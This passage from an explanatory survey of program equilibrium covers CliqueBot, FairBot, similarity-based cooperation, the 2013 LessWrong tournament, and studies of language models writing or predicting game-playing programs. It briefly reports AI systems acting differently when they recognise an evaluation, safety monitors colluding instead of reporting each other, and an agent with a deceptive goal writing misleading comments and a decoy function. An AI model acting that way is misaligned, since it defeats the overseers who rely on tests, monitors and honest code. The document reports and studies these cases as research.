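Signals such as Robson's secret handshake fail for the same reason. In an example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a label from 1 to 100 and a rule for responding to the other player's label. Both players defect in every equilibrium, because a player can submit any label with any rule.

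Honest players can also end up running something other than the code they show. A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run, and in 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described one that secretly added a back door to the Unix login program. It also added the code for this trick to every new version of the compiler, using the same technique as a quine. Someone could read the source code of both the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

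### When a fake sometimes fails

Suppose a fake works with probability f, and otherwise the opponent's program receives the real code. A player who shows K but runs DefectBot gets 3 with probability f and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2f. An honest player gets 2, so two copies of K remain an equilibrium as long as f is at most 1/2. With other payoffs the limit is (R − P)/(T − P). This is the same as the limit on e for a defector who faces Grounded FairBot, because in both cases the opponent cooperates with the defector with a fixed probability.

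Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a similar calculation to explain why people cooperate in one-shot games. A player who intends to cooperate believes that the other player would notice a switch to defection with probability α and would then defect too. Otherwise, the player expects the other to cooperate with probability β. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, then

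- cooperating earns βb − c on average,
- defecting earns (1 − α)βb.

Cooperating is better if αβb > c. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, b is 2 and c is 1, so a player who is sure the other will cooperate (β = 1) needs α to be above 1/2. If β is 0.8, α has to be above 0.625. If β is 1/2 or less, cooperating is never better, even if the other player would certainly notice the switch (α = 1).

The model depends only on what players believe. Nobody in an anonymous experiment can see the other person's intentions, but Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring expectations from everyday life, where intentions are often visible. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. Someone who submits a program can't rely on such beliefs, because an opponent who knows that fakes always work will use one.

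### Changes that the opponent can't detect

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both fake code and partly hidden code. In their model, each program receives information that depends on the opponent's program. If several programs produce the same information, the opponent can't tell them apart.

A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change its program's move without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any information it might receive and any move, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that information.

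The theorem says that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same outcomes as the original game. The outcomes of its equilibria are exactly the original game's Nash equilibria, as long as players choose their programs and moves without randomizing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The proof for this game is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and Row's program returns C.
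2. Row can submit a different program that looks the same to Column's program but returns D.
3. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it makes the same move.
4. Row now gets 3 instead of 2 if Column's program cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Row gains either way, so the original programs were not in equilibrium.
5. Row's program must therefore return D in any equilibrium, and by the same argument so must Column's.

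Two DefectBots are in equilibrium whatever the players can see, because DefectBot ignores its information. When the code is fully visible, the proof fails at step 2, since any change to K's move also changes the text the opponent reads.

The theorem also applies to a player who can test the opponent's program but can't read it. Suppose Column's program learns only how Row's program behaves against a fixed list of test opponents. Row can submit a program that behaves well in all these tests and defects in the actual game. Testing can prevent this only if Row's program can't distinguish the game from a test, as in Grounded FairBot's simulations. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that can recognize an evaluation pose the same problem.

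Programs can still cooperate when part of their code is hidden, as long as the hidden part can't change the move. For example, if two programs cooperate because they share an opening, as described earlier, the players could hide everything after that opening, because none of it runs when the two meet.

Even a single bit of information can be enough. Suppose the organizer compares the two texts and gives each program only the result, and both players submit this:

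```
MatchBot(texts_match):
    if texts_match: return C
    else: return D
```

Two MatchBots are in equilibrium for the same reason as two CliqueBots, even though neither MatchBot reads any of the other's code. The theorem doesn't apply because no other program produces a match with MatchBot, so a player can't replace MatchBot with a defector that looks the same.

### Measuring how different two programs are

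MatchBot is as brittle as CliqueBot. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues replace the single bit with a number that measures how different the two programs are. Each program receives only this number, with some random noise added, and cooperates if the number is low enough. A trusted mediator could supply the number, or the programs might learn that their owners generated them from the same code base.

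In the paper's main example, each player chooses a threshold. The difference between two programs is the distance between their thresholds. For each program, the organizer adds a separate random amount between 0 and 1 to this distance. A program cooperates if the resulting number is at most its threshold and defects otherwise.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. If the first player lowers its threshold to 0.8, the distance becomes 0.2.

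- The first player's program cooperates if 0.2 plus the noise is at most 0.8, which happens with probability 0.6.
- The second player's program cooperates if 0.2 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens with probability 0.8.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The first player therefore averages 1 − 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2, as before. The table shows the results when the first player's threshold changes and the second player's stays at 1. The last column uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but raises the other player's by 3.

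| First player's threshold | First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player's average (3, 2, 1, 0) | First player's average (4, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With either set of payoffs, a program can't earn more by using a threshold other than 1, so it is an equilibrium for both programs to use 1. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the equilibrium isn't strict, because any threshold from 0.5 to 1 does equally well.

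If a player lowers their program's threshold by a small amount x, its probability of cooperating falls by 2x, because the threshold falls by x and the distance grows by x. The opponent's probability falls by only x, because its threshold stays the same. The player saves 2x times the cost of cooperating and loses x times the benefit of the other's cooperation, so cooperation is an equilibrium only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. With payoffs of 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, for example, the benefit is only 1.5 times the cost, and a player who lowers the threshold to 0.5 averages 1.75 instead of 1.5.

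If the benefit is at least twice the cost, any threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium when both players choose it. Any two thresholds of 0 or less also form an equilibrium, in which both programs always defect. The players still have to coordinate, but a small mismatch lowers their payoffs much less than it does with CliqueBot. If one player chooses 1 and the other 0.9, they average 1.7 and 2 respectively, while two CliqueBots with slightly different texts get 1 each.

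### Noise and unequal outcomes

More noise doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation. If the organizer adds up to 10 instead of up to 1, the players can multiply their thresholds by ten, and every probability stays the same. The shape of the noise matters more. If it has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, and a program that cooperates whatever number it receives is CooperateBot. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and normally distributed noise, two programs are in equilibrium only if they share a threshold no higher than the most likely noise value. At best, each program cooperates half the time, and both players average 1.5.

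*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, there is some measure of difference that makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure in the proof is 0 if the two agreed programs meet and 1 otherwise. The organizer then does CliqueBot's comparison for the players, and unfair outcomes are possible again, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time.

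More natural measures rule out such outcomes. Suppose the measure meets three conditions:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No program looks more similar to a given program than that program's own copy does.
- A player can make any move while looking as different from the opponent as possible.

Suppose also that the game is symmetric and that each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one determined by their own move and the other by their opponent's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then both players get the same payoff in the best equilibria, meaning those where no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving the other less. Part of the proof shows that a player who was getting less than the other could often do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

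This removes much of the bargaining problem that Tennenholtz's construction leaves open, since the players no longer have to agree on how to divide the gains. But someone still has to choose the measure, and it has to reflect how the programs behave. In the threshold example, a program that always defects counts as infinitely different from one with a threshold of 1. If the measure compared only variable names, a defector could copy another program's names and count as identical to it.

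A player may also be able to tamper with the reported difference. If a defector can make it 0 with probability f, its average payoff is at least 1 + 2f against a program that always cooperates when it sees a 0, so full cooperation breaks down when f is above 1/2, just as it does with fake code. Large language models may be especially easy to mislead. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that most of the nine models they tested cooperated more when told that the other player was similar, and that some did so even when the similarity score was random noise.

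### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

People can work out good thresholds by hand in a game with two moves. Oesterheld and colleagues made a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma for *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* to test whether neural networks could learn the same behavior. Each network receives ten numbers and the measured difference from its opponent, and outputs three numbers. One fixed function gives the outputs that count as full cooperation, and another gives those that count as full defection. A network's outputs can also fall in between, and its payoff depends on how close both networks' outputs are to those of each function. Each network gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

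The measure of difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise. So the networks have to learn what cooperation is as well as when to cooperate.

The researchers trained the networks in turns, changing one to improve its own payoff while keeping the other fixed. Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. This happens because defecting is the best response to any opponent that ignores similarity, so neither network gains by starting to respond to it.

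In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was low and defect when it was high. The researchers then trained the networks against each other in turns, as before. In 26 of the 28 runs, the networks settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all runs was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two networks' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

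The researchers tested whether the successful runs had reached an equilibrium by making 10,000 small random changes to each network. None of the changes improved a network's payoff against its opponent, except in one run, where three did.

The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but less when they trained against each other. The first stage also largely takes the place of an agreement between the players, since both networks go through the same special training. Unlike CliqueBots, though, the networks don't have to share any text, and each starts from its own random values.

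A network trained this way to tell its copies from random networks may also fail to recognize a skilled defector that resembles it. Another training method, which takes into account how the opponent will learn, sometimes produced cooperation without the first stage, but its results were much less reliable and could change with the random starting values alone.

Population models had already suggested that partial information could support some cooperation. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, consider players who mostly imitate existing strategies and can identify how an opponent will behave before they play. In the published version (2007), the long-run outcome is efficient if players recognize each other's strategies perfectly. If recognition is imperfect, the outcome is not fully efficient, but it gets closer as the information becomes more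 accurate. Players using the strategies that survive reward opponents who are likely to play the same way.

### How much does a program need to know?

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information programs need to cooperate in a game with eight programs. The eight are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate the opponent against stand-ins such as CooperateBot and DefectBot. CliqueBot isn't one of the eight. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

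Instead of the opponent's code, each program receives a list of probabilities, one for each of the eight programs the opponent might be. The actual opponent gets the highest probability, and programs that resemble it get more than programs that don't. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways:

- The behavioral signal depends on how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. CooperateBot and DefectBot differ against all eight, while DupocBot and DefectBot differ against only three.
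- The syntactic signal depends on how many changes it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, relative to the size of the larger tree.

A program then works out what it would do against each possible opponent on the list. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. Suppose DupocBot receives probabilities of 0.5 for another DupocBot, 0.3 for CooperateBot and 0.2 for DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.8. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 but not if it is 0.9. Unlike the original, this version of DupocBot can be exploited, because it may cooperate with an opponent that turns out to be DefectBot.

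The researchers define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It ranges from 0, when the signal reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. A signal that narrows the eight programs down to four removes 1 bit, so its transparency is 1/3.

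For each caution level, the researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution level | Behavioral signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
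| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a behavioral signal and a caution level of 0.8, full cooperation abruptly becomes possible when transparency rises from 0.47 to 0.48. At 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. From 0.48 upward, full cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

At a caution level of 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain. Below full transparency, every program on the list, including DefectBot, has some probability of being the opponent. DupocBot never cooperates with DefectBot, so the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with can't reach 1 until the signal identifies the opponent exactly.

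The researchers also simulated populations under replicator dynamics. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and also when the programs could read each other's code. Below the threshold, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioral signal. In those ranges, the populations kept cycling among four programs, and both programs in a pair cooperated about a fifth of the time.

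The exact thresholds depend on the programs' simple decision rule as well as on the information they receive. Each opponent always produces the same list of probabilities, and with the behavioral signal, all eight programs produce different lists whenever transparency is above 0. A program that knew how the organizer calculated the list could therefore identify the opponent from it, even at low transparency. The programs in the experiment can't do this because they only add up probabilities.

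The results also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem. The assumption affects DupocBot's games against two of the simulating programs, where DupocBot fails, in the table, to find the proofs it needs. If it can find them, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher caution levels, full cooperation is then also an equilibrium in some ranges of low transparency, stops being one as transparency rises, and later becomes one again.

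Duclaux and colleagues argue that cooperation between programs isn't always desirable. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another. If the systems cooperate with each other, they can collude instead of reporting each other, so a designer may want to limit what they can learn about one another.

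## Testing programs in tournaments, simulated populations and games between language models

The equilibrium proofs take the opponent's program as given. In practice, CliqueBot's payoff depends mostly on how many other players submit the same text, which no proof can establish. Tournaments show which programs people submit, and simulated populations show which programs spread from a given starting mix. In more recent experiments, language models write the programs.

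### The LessWrong tournament of 2013

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong, an online forum, and posted the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each entry was a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code but not its own, so an author who wanted the program to recognize itself had to write a quine. Every program played one round against every other program. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

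Each program had ten seconds to move. If it crashed or ran out of time, it got the score it would have gotten by cooperating, and its opponent got the score it would have gotten against a defector. Stalling therefore never earned more points than defecting. But the prize, half a bitcoin (then worth about $50), went to the program with the highest total, so contestants could also gain by lowering other programs' scores.

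Each person could contribute to only one entry, and contestants could not copy each other's code. Without these rules, one participant noted, whoever submitted the most copies of a CliqueBot would have won. Participants also discussed starting their programs with the same 117 characters and cooperating with any program that did the same, but the ban on copying ruled this out. Since CliqueBot could never have met a copy of itself, it would have defected in every game, just like DefectBot. It seems that nobody entered either program.

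The tournament had 21 entries, many under pseudonyms. Margaret Sy won with 39 points from 20 games, using a program that defected with 80% probability. The programs in second and third place chose between cooperating and defecting by a coin flip. None of these three programs read the opponent's code.

Luck played a large part in this. Three people submitted CooperateBots, which made identical moves but scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times, and the three CooperateBots' averages then differed by less than 0.1. The order at the top changed too:

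| Entry | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | simulated the opponent and applied a further test | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated the opponent and looked for changes in its code | 34 | 34.4 |
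| NateBot | simulated the opponent | 33 | 32.9 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | flipped a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | flipped a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

Quinn's program waited in order to hurt opponents that simulated it. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and get 0 instead of 1. Selbram's program copied the move it saw in its simulation, but only if the opponent could correctly reproduce its own code. Selbram expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but it defected in all 20 games of the original tournament.

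The two programs with the best averages cooperated with almost nobody. Defecting scored well because many entries cooperated without making sure that the opponent would too. The field averaged about 1.47 points per game, roughly halfway between the scores for universal defection and universal cooperation.

CliqueBot's main advantage is that it cooperates with copies of itself, but in a field this easy to exploit, that would have gained it little even if the rules had allowed copies. Selbram's program averaged about 1.8 points per game, and a CliqueBot gets 2 from a copy. If five people had submitted the same CliqueBot, and the other 16 programs had treated it as they treated selbram's, each copy would have scored about 36.9 in total, less than one point more than selbram's single entry.

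### How the programs that read code fared

Before the deadline, NateBot's author had published a plan for programs that simulate their opponents. Each program would simulate its opponent against a version of itself one level lower, with CooperateBot at level 0. An opponent can exploit a level-10 program only by cooperating with level 9 and defecting against level 10. Each program would draw its level at random when it started, so an opponent would have to guess the level. If the opponent guessed too high, both programs would cooperate, and if it guessed too low, both would defect.

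This repairs the level counter described earlier, provided that the opponent can't tell the real program from its simulated copies. BloodyShrimp wrote a program to tell them apart. In a simple version of the plan, only the real program contains the code that picks a random level, while its copies contain a fixed number, so the two differ in length. BloodyShrimp's program defected if it found such a difference. According to BloodyShrimp, it mostly caught simpler programs that tested their opponents against stock programs. Few contestants had followed the plan.

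Other attempts failed because of bugs. One contestant, nshepperd, wrote a program loosely based on PrudentBot, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code, because the Scheme command for running code behaved differently in the tournament than nshepperd had expected. CliqueBot avoids such errors because it compares the text of programs without running them.

Simulation was also unreliable against programs that chose their moves at random, since such a program may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the actual game. In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, several participants regretted not having checked for this. A program could have defected against any opponent that ignored its code, or simulated each opponent several times.

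A few entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, which is a very loose form of matching. The program in last place cooperated with selbram's because selbram's code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot contains none of the words it searched for. BloodyShrimp, whose program tried to recognize its own copies, advised anyone entering a later tournament against the same programs to include the word "LightninRoy". A defector could include that word too.

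One contestant announced in advance that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. According to another participant, the program instead defected against exactly those programs. Quinn's program had cooperated with CooperateBots partly because Quinn hoped this would lead opponents of the announced kind to cooperate. Other contestants could not rely on the announcement, because only the code determined what the program would do.

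The tournament shows that people who write programs separately, for fun and in an unfamiliar language, produce very varied programs. It doesn't test how well exact matching works, because its rules kept CliqueBot from playing a copy of itself, the only opponent it cooperates with.

### Populations that reach cooperation

Three of the tournament's programs reappear in the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, who used the same eight programs and payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their experiment on partial information. Here the programs see each other's full code. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, the set includes:

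- **TitForTatBot**, which cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- **DBot**, which defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- **OBot**, which cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot**, which cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and also cooperates with either CooperateBot or a simulated copy of EBot's "self".

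The last three come from the tournament. The researchers worked out the result of every pairing and then calculated all the equilibria, including those in which players choose their programs at random. The equilibria form three separate groups:

| Programs in use | Both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | always | 2 |
| CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 11 times in 18 | 1.5 |
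| DefectBot, alone or mixed with up to 1/3 OBot | never | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, DupocBot makes up at least a ninth of the mixture, because CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can't keep out every exploiter by themselves. Let c be the share of CooperateBot and t the share of TitForTatBot, with DupocBot making up the rest.

1. DefectBot earns 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two programs. It gains nothing by entering if 3c is at most 2, so c can be at most 2/3.
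2. OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot. It gains nothing if 2c + 3t is at most 2.
3. With c at its maximum of 2/3, t can be at most 2/9. Together they make up 8/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot.

The researchers ran replicator dynamics on 1,000 random starting mixtures to find out which equilibria a population would reach. All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, and it was the only survivor in eight.

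The result depends somewhat on the set of programs. Removing CupodBot didn't change it, but when the researchers added two "troll" programs, only 975 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and 23 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. DupocTrollBot caused this by defecting against DupocBot and cooperating with everyone else, even DefectBot. DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0, so DupocBot can become very rare and take a long time to recover.

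When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DupocBot against the original eight programs, but its text differs, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. A second program that cooperates when it finds a proof therefore protects the population against an opponent that targets one program's text.

The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. If DupocBot can find the proofs it needs in those games, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation, and the rest are still at full defection when the simulation ends.

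### What CliqueBot would have changed

CliqueBot was not among the eight programs or the twelve in the largest set. Its definition implies that it would have defected against all eight, as DefectBot does, and earned 2 against its own copies.

That would have created another cooperative equilibrium, in which everyone submits the same CliqueBot. CliqueBot and DupocBot defect against each other, so neither could spread in a population of the other. If only these two were present, the more common one would take over.

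CliqueBot would probably have done worse than DupocBot at the start. In an evenly mixed population, DupocBot scores 2 against TitForTatBot and 3 against CupodBot, while CliqueBot would score 0 against both because they would defect in return. CliqueBot would do better against DupocTrollBot, which would cooperate while CliqueBot defected.

The simulation also gives every program a fixed text, so all copies of DupocBot are identical. A CliqueBot in such a simulation would always recognize other CliqueBots. In practice, different people would write CliqueBots with different texts, and a fair test would have to give each version its own small share of the population. Even a simulation that included CliqueBot could therefore overstate how well exact matching would work.

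### Can a population of FairBots decay?

As mentioned earlier, CooperateBots can become common by chance in a population of FairBots and let DefectBots in. One argument for CliqueBot is that such a population will therefore end up with DefectBots, even though the remaining FairBots punish them.

The payoffs support the first part of this argument, but not all of the conclusion. The table uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and shows what each program earns in four populations:

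| FairBots | CooperateBots | DefectBots | FairBot earns | CooperateBot earns | DefectBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | almost none | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 80% | almost none | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

DefectBots can't spread until CooperateBots make up more than half the population. Once DefectBots spread, they hurt CooperateBots more than they hurt FairBots. In the last row, so few CooperateBots remain that FairBots earn the most, because FairBots cooperate with each other and can't be exploited. As long as some FairBots survive, they can take over again.

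The decline is more serious in a small population, where chance can remove a program. If N programs all earn the same, the descendants of a single mutant eventually replace all the others with probability 1/N. So a population of FairBots can become all CooperateBots, and then a single DefectBot can appear whose descendants take over. Cooperation could return if new FairBots appeared, because a FairBot never earns less than the DefectBots around it and earns more whenever it meets another FairBot.

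PrudentBot only delays the problem. It defects against CooperateBots, so they can't spread among PrudentBots. But FairBots can, because PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, and CooperateBots can spread once FairBots are common.

A population of CliqueBots doesn't go through this process, because selection removes every variant before it can become common, including any improvements.

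The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues don't show which effect matters more, because they contain no mutations and nothing happens by chance after the starting mixture is drawn. CooperateBots survived in 962 of the 1,000 final populations, but nothing in the model could make them more common afterward. Testing the argument would require simulating finite populations in which new programs keep appearing.

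### Learning agents

In these populations, the programs stay the same and only their shares change. A learning agent instead adjusts its own strategy after each game. Adrian Hutter's 2020 paper *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* studied two such agents, each able to predict how the other would respond to it. Each agent had to ignore its opponent with some small probability, much as Grounded FairBot does, to prevent an endless chain of predictions.

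The agents also took into account how their opponent would learn. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this reliably led to mutual cooperation. It worked much less well in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, and sometimes produced the worst outcome for both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the paper as evidence that transparent learning agents don't reach cooperative equilibria, but this claim fits the Chicken results better than the Prisoner's Dilemma results.

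Exact matching would be hard to learn in this way. These agents improve by making small changes to their parameters, but a CliqueBot defects against any agent that isn't identical to it. Becoming more similar to the CliqueBot therefore wouldn't raise an agent's payoff until the match was exact.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Language models can read and write programs, so they could in principle judge an opponent's code without exact matching, formal proof or simulation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Given a strategy's code, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategy to check the prediction.

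They also used the "masked" code described earlier, which has no comments or informative class names, and the "obfuscated" code, in which every name is replaced. About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained a trace of the original strategy's name. The table shows the share of correct predictions for three of the models. GPT-4.1 had instructions to reason step by step, while the other two are built to reason before they answer.

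| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The models did worse on the 85 strategies that involve chance. Reasoning step by step greatly improved weaker models' performance. It raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

Suppose two players submitted programs that cooperate whenever a model predicts that the opponent will, and that the model is wrong 12% of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two such programs would average 1.88 each, compared with 1.1 in a population split into ten equal cliques. A defector would average only 1.24 against one of these programs, so a player would do worse by defecting.

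This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model misjudges all programs equally often. Someone who wanted to exploit such a program could keep rewriting a DefectBot until the model misjudged it. The test is also easier than the problem a builder needs to solve. CooperateBot and Tit for Tat both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so they get the same label, although only Tit for Tat responds to defection.

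All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In 2026, the agents that wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues could already help prove how programs would move against each other. Lean checks such proofs, so their correctness doesn't depend on a model's accuracy.

### Language models writing the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, write programs and play them against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, both agents wrote a new program, first describing the strategy in words and then turning it into Python. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game.

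When writing a program, an agent could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The finished program received its own current source code and the opponent's. The agents had one of three goals:

- to maximize their own score,
- to maximize it while cooperating where possible and avoiding deception,
- to maximize it, using deception where that helped.

One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

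All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against opponents with the cooperative goal. Agents with the other two goals exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but those with the deceptive goal didn't do much better than their opponents.

The researchers measured how much each program used its opponent's code by tracing how the text of that code flowed through the program and whether it influenced the program's decisions. This use dropped sharply after the first stage in both games, but the agents kept responding to each other. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs were developed independently of the opponent's previous one. The agents had shifted from writing programs that read the opponent's code to reading it themselves between stages.

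In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many turned into variants of Tit for Tat. This makes sense in a ten-round game, where a program can see what its opponent did in the previous round. The fall in code reading doesn't show that programs would stop reading code in a one-shot game, which has no previous round to look at.

Exact matching was possible in this setup but very unlikely, because two agents writing at the same time would almost never produce the same text. If each copied the other's last program, they would swap texts and still differ. For the programs to match, one agent would have to copy while the other left its program unchanged.

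Some agents tried to mislead anyone who read their code. In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step, with comments describing it as a simple heuristic and a decoy function named `naive_greedy_move`. The submitted program made the predictions but didn't include the decoy. Misleading comments and names might fool a language model that reads the code, but they can't fool CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose code differs from its own.

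The researchers then used the average payoffs between the three kinds of agent to model a population with replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mixture. Because an agent with a fixed goal kept writing new code, these results are about the agents' goals, not particular programs, and don't establish that any pair of programs was in equilibrium.

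### Programs that look for similarity

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner looked for a less brittle version of exact matching. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that decide whether to cooperate by analyzing the opponent's code, for example by searching for keywords. Two agents each wrote a program without coordinating, and the programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers repeated this ten times.

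The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two separately written CliqueBots would have defected in every round.

It isn't clear how much of this cooperation came from similarity. The instructions suggested cooperating at the start and falling back on a strategy such as Tit for Tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that followed this advice could cooperate for all 20 rounds without finding anything similar in each other's code. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have had the programs play a single round, or hidden the opponent's code from some of them.

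Both agents also had the same instructions, and neither was trying to exploit the other. One suggested rule was that a program might cooperate if the opponent's code was very short, such as fewer than five lines. A program with this rule could cooperate with DefectBot, which needs only two lines. The experiment shows that programs written separately by the same model can cooperate, but not that they can't be exploited.

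Ordinary language raises a further difficulty for matching. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* describes a contest in which participants submit a few paragraphs explaining how their agent behaves, and everyone can see all the strategies. Two descriptions are as easy to compare as two programs, but someone or something has to interpret them. If a language model does so with some randomness, identical texts can lead to different moves. CliqueBot's guarantee would then require the same text, model and random choices.
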